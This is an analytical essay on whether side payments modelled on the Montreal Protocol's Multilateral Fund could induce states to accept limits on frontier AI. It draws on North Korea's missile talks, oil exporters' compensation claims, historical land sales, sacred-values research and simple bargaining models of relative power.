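# Why money can pay for pollution control but rarely for strategic restraint, and what this means for AI agreements

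## What compensation funds pay for and why the model is proposed for AI

A compensation fund is a pool of money that some parties to a treaty pay into so that others can afford to comply. The best-known one belongs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that commits every country to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1991 the treaty's Multilateral Fund has helped developing countries meet their obligations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

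Few international agreements have a record like that, and several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose following the Fund's example by offering states money, technology or some other benefit for joining agreements on the most powerful AI systems. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the Fund's money pays for.

### How the Multilateral Fund works

For example, a factory may make refrigerators cooled by a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of the chemicals the treaty bans. It can switch to isobutane, which cools well and does not harm the ozone layer. But isobutane is flammable, so the factory needs new filling machines, gas detectors, better ventilation and staff training. If these cost $1.5 million, and suitable compressors add $300,000 a year for the first two years, the Fund pays the extra $2.1 million. It does not pay for the factory or the refrigerators, because the owner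 keeps both, and the country goes on making refrigerators.

That $2.1 million is an abatement cost, the amount a state spends to do the same thing in a cleaner or safer way. The transfer that covers it is a side payment, something of value that a state receives for accepting an agreement it would otherwise refuse. *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2019) explains why environmental agreements need such payments. Some countries gain less than others from cutting emissions, so they may do better by staying out even where the world as a whole would gain from their joining.

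Let c be a country's abatement cost, b its own benefit from the treaty and t the payment it receives. The country joins if b + t is at least c. The donors, who gain B if it joins, will pay any t up to B. A payment that suits both sides therefore exists whenever B + b is at least c. If c is 10, b is 4 and B is 20, any payment between 6 and 20 leaves both sides better off. This calculation leaves out what donor and recipient might later do to each other, which doesn't matter when the treaty is about refrigerators.

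Kerr and colleagues found that donors who cannot commit in advance can sustain the most cooperation by paying after a country has invested in clean technology but before its emissions are known. Paying for results costs donors less when it works, but it works in fewer cases.

Every three years the parties decide how much to put into the Multilateral Fund, after an expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, estimates what developing countries will need. The Fund's published budgets are $160 million for 1991–1993, between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023, and $965 million for 2024–2026. They add up to about $6.2 billion, but the amount of new money is somewhat lower because the parties roll unspent funds into later budgets.

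At a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, that ended early on 7 November 2026, the parties cut the figure to $695 million for 2027–2029, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the expert panel had put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The dispute was over how much to pay. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, while many delegates thought it fell short of real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The panel's estimates support the delegates' view, since $695 million is 57 per cent of the low estimate and 41 per cent of the high one.

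The sums per country are small. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) puts the funding for first-stage HFC plans in 91 developing countries at $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million each. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

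### Why so little money was enough

For most uses of CFCs, chemists could name a substitute that factories could buy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers that draws lessons from the Montreal Protocol, lists identifiable alternative technologies among the conditions for the protocol's success, along with scientific consensus on the risk and arrangements for sharing the cost. Where there is no good substitute, the phase-out is still slow. In July 2026 the parties were still discussing the use of halon 1301, a fire suppressant, in civil aircraft (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). The Secretariat also warns that new refrigerants alone will not be enough for HFCs, because demand for air conditioning is growing so fast.

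Donors and recipients could also estimate the costs, because machines and chemicals have prices. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) is a full volume estimating the funding needed for a single three-year period. The estimate is rough, with the top of the range more than a third above the bottom, but it gives both sides a common starting point for negotiation.

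Donors also benefited from the Fund. CFCs thin the ozone layer worldwide wherever they are released, so rich countries that had given them up would still have been harmed if developing countries had expanded production. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone. The Fund's entire budget since 1991 comes to about $2,700 per American death avoided. This calculation makes the Fund look more effective than it was, because the estimate credits the whole treaty, including what rich countries did at their own expense. But even if a donor credited the Fund with only a tenth of those avoided deaths, the cost would be about $27,000 each, which the donor could still consider good value.

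### Frontier AI and why states want it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A general system can write software, analyse documents and help plan an experiment, whereas older AI programs did a single job. Developers train these systems on huge amounts of data with many thousands of specialised chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore defines frontier models as those trained with the most computing power so far, which may also pose significant risks to national security. The chips and data centres are large, expensive and visible, which is partly why people think a treaty could cover them.

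Few states are competing to lead in AI development. As of January 2025, they were mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that even governments worried enough to negotiate a limit would expect unrestricted development to raise growth rates substantially and for a long time. Economists disagree about the likely effect. Dennis and colleagues cite some who expect it to be modest and others who think governments should plan for far-reaching automation within a decade.

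The same generality makes AI attractive to militaries. A model that finds flaws in software can protect a country's networks or break into a rival's, and its owner need not decide in advance which. American and Chinese leaders have both declared global leadership in AI a national priority, and the United States restricts exports of AI chip technology to China. The rivalry continues despite diplomacy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance, while the current US administration, as *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* notes, stresses lighter regulation and American technological leadership. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a government's incentives when it signs an agreement may also depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of the next.

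### Who proposes inducements, and for what

Much of the money under discussion would buy more AI. The proposed Global Fund on AI aims to raise $3 billion for basic capacity in developing countries, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). A United Nations report traces the idea to an advisory body that in 2024 wanted to help countries adapt and build models for local needs. The payers and recipients would be similar to those of the Multilateral Fund, but the recipients promise no restraint in return. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) describes a scheme closer to the environmental original, in which developers would need risk-weighted permits for computing power. Revenue from auctioning the permits could pay for AI infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies.

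Other proposals attach conditions to the benefits. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe outlines a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home and keep high-risk models out of the hands of non-members. In return, they would share in AI's benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the dangers of its spread. An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), offers membership as the inducement. States that would otherwise have no part in the race would get some influence over a joint project to build advanced AI safely, and a share of what it produced.

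The GovAI report, the fullest treatment of the subject, uses the term benefit sharing for giving other states access to AI's economic or social benefits through money, models, computing power or skills. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could make this access conditional on joining safety agreements. They also suggest that sharing could calm a race. For example, a state with a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, at a cost of 5 to compete, would gain 5 on average by racing. It would do better to take an assured share worth 8 and stay out.

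As the GovAI report recognises, the reasoning in that example holds only if the promise of benefits is credible. Leading states could go back on it, leaving recipients who had planned around the benefits more dependent than before. Sharing the technology itself can also backfire. By narrowing the gap, it may raise a laggard's chance of winning and so draw in a state that would have stayed out of the race. The report does consider sharing benefits with competitor states, as reassurance that a dominant United States would respect their basic economic and security interests, but expects greater political and security difficulties there.

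*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found a similar set of inducements. The first is a joint research laboratory that pools money and talent. The second is benefit sharing, which the paper describes as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. The third is trade, which is as much a threat as an offer. An international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict their AI trade with the rest. The paper treats all three as additions to the main reason for signing, which is to reduce the risk that AI poses to the signatories themselves.

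The proposals are more cautious than simply paying states to stop, and most are aimed at states behind the frontier. Paying for restraint is harder when a state already has frontier AI or could soon have it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recommends approaches similar to the Montreal Protocol's, but adds that AI has more immediate competitive implications than climate change.

### The case against relying on money

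That competitive element is the starting point of an argument that the fund model fails where it would matter most. It has four premises.

1. A state that gives up AI capability loses power relative to its rivals as well as income. The power in question is strategic power, meaning capability that improves what a state can obtain or resist in a dispute with another state. A country that changed its refrigerants gave up none.
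2. Money cannot make good that loss on terms the payer will accept. A rival has to ask what the recipient will do with the money, and a sum large enough to restore the recipient's position may cost the payer the advantage it was paying for.
3. Promised payments lose their backing once the power is gone. If the payer pays because the other state could otherwise build something dangerous, then a state that can no longer build it has little hold over the payer when the next instalment falls due.
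4. A security guarantee, which is a promise to defend a state if someone attacks it, can make good part of the loss. The case against cash does not need this premise. It matters for what negotiators could put on the table instead.

If the premises about money are right, cash alone will not buy restraint from states whose main loss would be power. But a country with no real prospect of building frontier AI gives up little power by promising not to build it, so the comparison with a refrigerator factory may be fair in its case.

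## Three kinds of loss: costs, income and power

An agreement can make a state spend money, lose income or lose power over other states. The first premise depends on this distinction, because money makes up for some of these losses better than others.

The cost of cutting pollution, such as the refrigerator factory's, is the easiest loss to compensate, because the owner can send the fund an invoice.

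Forgone income means the earnings a state gives up by not using an asset or technology. Suppose a mine sells ore for $100 million a year and costs $60 million a year to run. If the government closes it, and the miners and machines then earn $10 million a year elsewhere, the forgone income is $30 million a year. There are no invoices for the lost sales, but accountants can estimate them from past sales and current prices. A government that receives $30 million a year in compensation is as well off as before.

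Forgone power is the fall in what a state can obtain or resist in disputes with other states. It is harder to estimate because it depends on what rivals have. For example, two states might dispute something worth 200, with each expecting a share in proportion to its capability. If each has 50 units of capability, each expects 100. If one gives up 20 units, it has 30 against 50 and expects 75, a loss of 25. If the rival also gives up 20, the shares are equal again and the loss is zero. If the rival instead builds up to 70, the first state expects only 60, a loss of 40. The loss from giving up the same 20 units therefore depends on what the rival does, and the rival may decide that after the agreement is signed.

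Real disputes don't follow such a simple rule. A small lead may settle some of them, while a state whose other weapons already deter any attack may lose almost nothing by giving up a few units. Income also depends partly on what others do, since a new mine abroad can push down the price of ore. But a contract can tie the payment to the market price of ore, which isn't possible for power because it has no market price.

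Restrictions on a single data centre can cause all three kinds of loss. Suppose an AI treaty requires a government to install $50 million of monitoring equipment in the centre, which is an abatement cost. The treaty also forbids the centre's operator to train a more capable model, and the $2 billion a year that the model would have earned from customers is forgone income. The model would also have found flaws in the software of a rival's armed forces, and losing that ability is forgone power. A fund could pay for the equipment based on receipts and for the lost sales based on an estimate, but the government would still be weaker than if it had refused to sign.

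The mix of losses varies from state to state. If a country's data centres mostly rent computing power to foreign companies, nearly all of its loss may be income. The first premise is therefore true of only some states and some restrictions. Few governments have priced the income and the power from a single asset separately, though North Korea came close.

### North Korea's two answers about missiles

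In the late 1990s the United States wanted North Korea to stop selling ballistic missiles abroad and stop developing them for its own forces. On 16 June 1998 the official Korean Central News Agency published a commentary that dealt with the two demands separately. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 19 June, 1998* (1998) reproduces it.

According to the commentary, the exports were "aimed at obtaining foreign money we need at present", and if the United States wanted them to end, it should lift its economic embargo and compensate North Korea for the lost sales. This is a claim for forgone income. There was no sum in the commentary, but by July 2000, at talks in Kuala Lumpur, North Korean negotiators were asking for $1 billion a year. The American side refused, saying it would not pay North Korea to stop doing what it should not have been doing in the first place.

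In the commentary, North Korea asked for no money for the missiles it kept. It said it would continue developing, testing and deploying them for as long as it faced a military threat. It would discuss ending the programme only after the two countries had signed a peace agreement and the American threat was "completely removed". In terms of the example above, North Korea wanted its rival's capability to change before it would discuss reducing its own.

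The State Department answered the same day. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the department made better relations and an easing of sanctions depend on North Korea's restraint in both exporting missiles and developing its own. A single economic offer would have had to make up for lost power as well as lost income. On 22 June a North Korean Foreign Ministry spokesman rejected these terms. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 22 June 1998* (1998) quotes him as calling the lifting of sanctions necessary but ruling out "disarmament" in return. On 31 August North Korea fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan.

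The state news agency's commentary was an opening position in a negotiation, and North Korea had every reason to ask for a lot. It may have demanded a peace agreement because it expected never to get one, which would make the demand a way of refusing a deal. But if it had wanted as much cash as possible, it could have named a price for the missiles it kept, too. Whether the demand for security was sincere or an excuse, North Korea treated the missiles it sold and the missiles it kept as different kinds of asset.

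Later events make the division less clear. In September 1999 North Korea agreed to suspend long-range missile tests while talks went on, and the United States eased some of its economic sanctions. Economic relief thus secured some restraint in North Korea's own programme. The restraint was limited, since North Korea kept all its missiles and could resume testing whenever it chose, as it did in July 2006.

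In July 2000 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, made an offer that would have turned the long-range programme into an abatement problem. He told the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that he would drop the intercontinental programme if other countries launched two or three satellites a year for North Korea at their own expense. North Korea had described its rocket of August 1998 as a satellite launcher, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. If that was the rocket's real purpose, foreign launches would be a substitute for it, much as isobutane is for CFCs. Kim later said that he had made the offer laughingly and had not been serious, according to the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update 2000* (2000). American officials still explored a version of it that autumn, but President Clinton left office without a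 deal. The idea could only have worked to the extent that North Korea wanted satellites more than missiles.

### Oil exporters and the price of lost revenue

Oil exporters have sought compensation for longer than North Korea did, almost entirely for lost income. When a country burns less oil to protect the climate, it buys less from exporters such as Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *OPEC head backs Saudi compensation claims over lost oil revenues* traces the first Saudi proposal for compensation to the 1992 Rio conference, where the UN climate convention opened for signature.

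The convention and its Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for developed countries, both mention the harm that climate policies may do to energy exporters. Barnett and Dessai (2002), in *Articles 4.8 and 4.9 of the UNFCCC*, explain that members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) took this to mean assistance for lost oil revenue. Arab states later called on industrialised countries to compensate them for their losses under Kyoto. edie, in *Arab states demand compensation*, expected Western governments to disagree because those governments thought the provisions were for the poorest countries, not cash-rich oil producers.

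Oil exporters could put a figure on the income they expected to lose. In 1999 OPEC's director of research predicted that the organisation would lose $23 billion a year in export revenue if rich countries taxed carbon heavily enough to meet their Kyoto targets by 2010, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1999).

Independent estimates varied widely. A table by the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, compares several economic models. In one, the loss of oil revenue is 25 per cent if each country must meet its target alone, 13 per cent if developed countries can trade emission permits with each other, and 7 per cent if the whole world can trade. OPEC's own model gives 17, 10 and 8 per cent for the same cases. Other models measure the loss in national income or welfare, so the panel warns that direct comparison is difficult. Forgone income can thus be estimated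 much less exactly than an invoiced cost. Still, these figures all describe the same kind of loss, and negotiators could have agreed on a number between them.

No fund has paid exporters for unsold oil. They did get a permanent item on the agenda of the UN climate talks, called "response measures", which covers the effects that one country's climate policies have on others. According to *Climate Negotiations on Response Measures*, the exporters' demand for compensation drove this issue for its first two decades, before a larger group of countries took it up. The talks on it are still slow. At the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, which ended on 22 November 2026, governments failed to reach consensus on the forum that handles response measures (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

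The exporters' claim failed even though money can readily replace lost oil revenue. A side payment buys a state's consent, but importing countries can tax petrol or build wind farms without anyone else's consent, so the exporters had little to offer in return. The importers also saw no reason why a seller should have a right to future customers.

The exporters did have some leverage in the negotiations, because the climate conferences decide by consensus. Barnett and Dessai found that whenever poorer countries sought help in adapting to climate change, OPEC countries delayed that help by insisting on equal progress on their own claim. This gave them influence over the timetable, but it never made it worthwhile for the importers to pay.

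In 2007 Ecuador offered something it did control. It proposed to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from drilling. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the government gave up the plan. Both sides could understand the price, and nobody disputed that cash was suitable compensation, but too few donors wanted to pay. Money can replace forgone income, but only if someone wants the restraint enough to pay for it and cannot get it for less.

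Oil can also give exporters power, as Arab exporters showed in 1973 when they cut off supplies to countries that supported Israel. If the world no longer needed oil, exporters would lose that power too. In their claims, they counted revenue but did not put a price on this power.

### Why states have sold strategic land

Governments have sold large strategic territories for cash, which is odd if power is so hard to price. In 1803 France sold Louisiana, about 828,000 square miles between the Mississippi and the Rocky Mountains, to the United States for $15 million, or roughly three cents an acre. In 1867 Russia sold Alaska to the United States for $7.2 million, or about two cents an acre. Both territories had ports, rivers or coastline that mattered in war.

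Both sellers doubted they could keep the land. Napoleon had planned to supply Louisiana from the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, but a revolt and yellow fever had destroyed the army he sent there. War with Britain was weeks away, and the British navy could have cut off New Orleans. François Barbé-Marbois, the minister who negotiated the sale, recalled in his history of Louisiana that Napoleon expected the British to take the territory easily and wanted to put it out of their reach.

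Russia had fought Britain in the Crimean War of 1853–1856 and knew it could not defend Alaska from a naval attack or from British forces in Canada. Grand Duke Konstantin, the tsar's brother, urged a sale in 1857. He argued that the United States wanted to dominate all of North America and would take the colony sooner or later. The company that ran Alaska was also short of money.

The risk of losing land anyway lowers the price its owner should accept for it. Let V be what the land is worth to its owner, q the chance of losing it anyway, and H the extra harm if an enemy takes it. The lowest price the owner should accept is (1 − q)V − qH. If V is 100 and H is 15, that price is 8 when the chance of losing the land is 80 per cent, and 88.5 when the chance is 10 per cent. The land's strategic value is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the owner's chance of keeping it.

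Refused offers fit this account fairly well. In 1848 the United States was ready to pay Spain up to $100 million for Cuba, more than six times the price of Louisiana. Spain, which held the island firmly, refused. It lost Cuba fifty years later in a war with the United States. In 1946 Denmark refused $100 million in gold for Greenland. American forces stayed on the island under a defence agreement the two allies signed in 1951, which left the territory Danish. Denmark had sold what are now the US Virgin Islands to the United States for $25 million in 1917, after the American secretary of state hinted that the United States might occupy them if Germany seemed likely to get them.

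These cases are few, and the sellers had more than one motive. Napoleon needed money for his war, and Russia was short of money after losing a war. But the cases suggest that sellers accepted cash for strategic land when they had already written off much of its value. It also helped that neither seller planned to use the proceeds against the United States. Napoleon even hoped the sale would create a future naval rival to Britain.

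The comparison suggests that a state which expects to fall out of the AI race anyway should be willing to leave it for a fairly small payment. A state that expects to lead or keep up is closer to Spain in 1848, and may want more money than any fund could raise.

### When people refuse any price

When the Americans asked about buying Cuba, the Spanish foreign minister replied that his countrymen would rather see the island sunk in the ocean than transferred to another power, implying that no sum would be enough. Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for something, religious or not, that a person refuses to trade for any material benefit. If a technology becomes a sacred value for a nation, an offer of money may fail even if the technology brings no strategic power.

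Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with North American students, had found that people objected to such trades but often quickly found ways around their objections. Some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred" and that people would compromise on them if the benefit was large enough. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on people with a stake in a real dispute, surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza.

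Each person judged hypothetical peace deals. A randomly chosen third of each group saw a deal that required their own side to make a painful concession. Another third saw the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest saw the original deal with a symbolic concession from the other side, which brought no material gain. The concessions and added benefits were as follows.

| Respondents | Concession by their own side | Added benefit |
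|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years from Israel |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years from Israel |
| Settlers | Leave 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States |
| Settlers | Recognise the refugees' right of return as legitimate, without admitting any refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism |
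| Refugees | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the European Union |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish right to Israel and settle only in a Palestinian state | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence |

Everyone in the study disliked the concessions, but only some ruled them out whatever the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees. Adding a benefit to the deal increased both their anger and their support for violent opposition, while the others opposed the improved deal less.

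Symbolic concessions worked better on the absolutists. In one deal the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, and in another Israel apologised for wrongs done to the Palestinians. These concessions roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. They did not make respondents any more confident that the deal would work.

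The sums were fairly small, since a billion dollars a year came to about $140 per Israeli at the time. A much larger offer might have changed some minds. But a small sum should at worst have made no difference, and here it made matters worse. People reacted the same way when the added benefit was peace instead of money, so the size of the payment probably doesn't explain the reaction.

### The Iranian studies

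Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, asked whether a recent technology could become sacred, as land and holy cities have over centuries. They gave 75 Iranians an online survey in English about a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear programme and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. Half saw a version in which the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion.

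Eight people, or 11 per cent, formed the sacred group, who said that Iran should not stop the programme however great the benefits. Within this group, those who saw the version with money predicted more anger and less approval among Iranians than those who saw the version without. About half of all respondents said that stopping would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Yet the $40 billion made no measurable difference to the answers of the 67 people outside the sacred group.

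Eight people split between two versions of a question are very weak evidence. The researchers acknowledged the small number but argued that the effect was large and matched the earlier results from Israelis and Palestinians. The finding received more attention than it deserved. Within weeks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010), Newsweek was arguing that, for many Iranians, the programme had become a sacred value that overrode cost-benefit analysis.

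In a much larger follow-up a year later, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online in Farsi, more than half of them living in Iran. They asked 1,418 people about a nuclear energy programme and the other 579 about a nuclear weapons programme. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some respondents saw only that deal, some saw it with $40 billion for Iran, and some saw it with a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

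The share of respondents who would not give up the programme at any price was 14 per cent for nuclear energy and 13 per cent for nuclear weapons. The money or the threat lowered approval and raised expected anger among those who held nuclear energy sacred, but not among those who held nuclear weapons sacred. Respondents in general connected energy more closely than weapons with national respect and religious duty. Iranian officials had spent years defending nuclear energy as an inalienable right, while many religious leaders called the use of nuclear weapons forbidden.

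This result is the most useful for the first premise because weapons carry more strategic power than power stations do. If people reacted badly to money because they feared losing power, the reaction should have been stronger for weapons, but it was weaker, if it existed at all. Taboo and power therefore seem to be separate obstacles, and a state may face one without the other.

These results are somewhat uncertain. People who saw the payment and people who saw the threat of sanctions gave similar answers, so the researchers combined the two groups. The main result therefore does not isolate the effect of money. The fall in approval was only just significant by the usual standard, and that was in a one-sided test. Only 75 people held nuclear weapons sacred, too few to detect a modest effect. In a direct comparison of the two surveys, the difference in the backfire effect fell short of significance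 for anger and was far from it for approval.

The larger survey partly replicated the earlier one, and the same circle of researchers reported related results on disputes over Islamic law in Indonesia. Studies by independent teams, with larger sums and more absolutists, would provide stronger support. Brain-imaging studies have since found less activity in areas linked to deliberation when people consider fighting for sacred values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), a review of such research, warns that the participants were chosen for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to the general public.

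### From survey answers to government decisions

Surveys like these measure how members of the public react to a hypothetical deal. A government can use them to judge how much trouble it would face at home if it accepted one, and an uncompromising minority can cause a lot of it. In the larger Iranian survey, the 14 per cent of respondents who held the programme sacred felt closer to the regime than the others did, so they may have had disproportionate influence. The sample was also young, mostly male and highly educated, so it is hard to know what share of the national population held this view.

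The surveys can't measure the price a government would accept in private. Leaders see intelligence reports and face threats that survey respondents don't. They can also present a payment as something else, such as the return of frozen assets or compensation for past wrongs. And they may get a better offer if they seem less able to compromise than they are. Iran's leaders said for years that they would never give up their nuclear rights, and in 2015 they accepted limits on the programme in return for relief from sanctions.

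Interviews with leaders provide limited further evidence. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod 2008) compared the views of leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict with those of their publics. Ginges and colleagues quote one such leader, Ghazi Hamad, then spokesman of the Hamas-led Palestinian government, who said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and that negotiations over the right of return could follow. Hamad was a public figure speaking to a researcher and had his own reasons for saying this, but his statement fits the survey finding that a symbolic concession can make negotiation possible where an offer of money would prevent it.

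An apology or a gesture of respect could likewise help an AI agreement in a country where the national AI programme has become a matter of pride, and the other side would give up little by offering one. It would not satisfy a government that objects because its rival will be stronger. North Korea raised that objection in 1998 about the missiles it meant to keep.

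## What a payment does to the balance between rivals

North Korea objected in 1998 that giving up its missiles would leave it weaker against the United States. In principle, a large enough payment could outweigh such a loss. The second premise of the case against cash is that no rival will want to pay that much. To test this premise, suppose for now that both sides keep every promise. Governments can't enforce promises against each other, but if a bargain fails even when both sides are honest, better enforcement won't make it work.

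### Dividing a disputed prize

Economists who study conflict use a formula called a contest function to relate each side's power to the outcome of a dispute. The earlier example of two states dividing something worth 200 used the simplest version, in which a state's share of the prize equals its power divided by the total power of everyone in the dispute. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) notes that the share can mean either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or the fraction it gets. The formula can apply even when nobody fights. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) explains that states also use arms to bargain and to deter, so a negotiated border can reflect relative power too.

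Suppose state A has 60 units of power, state B has 40, and they dispute a prize worth 100. A expects to get 60 and B expects to get 40. An agreement then requires B to give up half its power while A keeps all of its own. B now has 20 of the remaining 80 units, so its expected share of the prize falls to 25 and A's rises to 75.

Without a payment, B would lose 15 by signing and A would gain 15, so B will not accept less than 15 and A will not pay more. The only payment both would accept is exactly 15, which leaves each where it started, so neither has any reason to negotiate. If inspections cost anything, the two states together lose by signing.

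The size of B's loss depends on the formula. A more general version raises each side's power to an exponent, m, which measures how decisive an advantage is. B's share falls from 31 to 10 when m is 2, but only from 45 to 37 when m is 0.5. Hirshleifer proposed another version, based on the difference in power instead of the ratio, for conflicts in which the weaker side has somewhere to retreat and need not lose everything. In all these versions A gains what B loses, because the shares add up to the whole prize.

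That equality also requires the two states to value the prize equally. If it is worth 200 to A and only 50 to B, then A gains 30 and B loses 7.5, and any payment from A to B between 7.5 and 30 leaves both better off. The sale of Louisiana was roughly this kind of bargain, since Napoleon expected to lose the territory anyway. Two governments that both consider AI central to their security have no such difference to exploit.

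### Where the room for a deal comes from

Pollution deals, such as those the Multilateral Fund paid for, produce a larger gain for the two sides to share. If B spends 5 on a cleaner factory that spares A damage worth 50, the net gain is 45.

Restraint between rivals can also create a joint gain if it lowers a danger that threatens both. Suppose B's restraint also makes a disastrous accident less likely, which is worth 10 to each state. B still loses 15 of the prize but gains 10 in safety, so it needs a payment of only 5. A gains 15 of the prize and 10 in safety, so it will pay up to 25. Any payment between 5 and 25 leaves both states better off.

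Let L be the part of the prize that moves from B to A, and d the value to each of the lower danger. B will accept a payment of at least L − d, and A will pay up to L + d. The difference is their joint gain, 2d, however large L is. The size of the power shift therefore affects the price of a deal, but whether any price suits both sides depends on the joint gain. If two governments think frontier AI is harmless, d is zero and their situation is the same as in the first example.

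Other costs and savings change the range of payments both states would accept. Weapons are expensive to keep, so a state that scraps them saves money and can accept a slightly smaller payment. Giving up AI is more likely to raise the payment a state needs, because AI earns money. Suppose restraint also costs B 25 in lost income, and A's companies pick up none of that business. B now needs 30 and A will still pay only 25, so the deal fails even though both states believe in the danger.

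A could also offer reciprocal restraint, in which each rival gives up a capability because the other does. If both halve their power, to 30 and 20 units, the shares stay at 60 and 40 and B needs no payment. The two might still argue over what counts as an equal cut. A cut of 20 units each would leave B with only a third of the prize if shares depend on the ratio of power, but would change nothing if shares depend on the difference.

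### When the recipient buys arms

So far we have assumed that B saves its payment, but B could instead spend it on weapons that the agreement doesn't cover. In the case with no shared danger, if A pays 15 and each unit of money buys one unit of power, B's power rises from 20 to 35. B's share rises from 25 to about 37, and A's falls from 75 to 63. After subtracting the payment, A has 48, compared with 60 if it had never signed.

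B also does badly, since it would have had 40 if it had saved the money. Arming makes sense for B only if weapons are cheaper or the prize is larger. If the prize is worth 200, B loses 30 from restraint, so A pays it 30. B can then spend all of that on arms and finish with 91, more than the 80 it expected before the agreement, while A finishes with 79 instead of 120. B would have bought those weapons earlier if it could have afforded them. The risk is therefore greatest when the recipient is short of money and cares a lot about the dispute, like North Korea in the 1990s.

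A payer that foresees this will offer less. In the example with the shared danger, A would pay up to 25 if it knew B would save the money. If A expects B to spend everything on arms, and the new arms don't bring the danger back, it can pay at most about 14 without losing. B needs only 5, so a deal is still possible, but the range of payments both would accept is less than half as wide. Without the shared danger, A can pay only about 8 without losing and B needs 15, so no deal is possible. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux counts this kind of conversion of money into arms among the obstacles to bargaining over power.

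### The dispute over relative gains

Scholars have argued since the 1980s about how often such worries stop states from cooperating. They distinguish absolute gains, which a state measures against its own earlier position, from relative gains, which it measures against a rival's gains.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that scholars who put their hopes in international institutions had misunderstood why states find cooperation hard. With no world government to protect it, a state has to worry that a partner who gains more today will threaten it later. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much weight it gives to the difference. If a state gains 10 and its partner gains 16, the deal is worth 4 to the state when k is 1, so it signs, but −2 when k is 2, so it refuses.

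Grieco's formula allows for payments, because money can even out two states' gains. In the shared-danger example, a payment of 15 leaves each state with a net gain of 10. If k is 1 for both, they will accept any payment between about 11.7 and 18.3. This range is narrower than 5 to 25, but negotiators could still agree on a figure within it.

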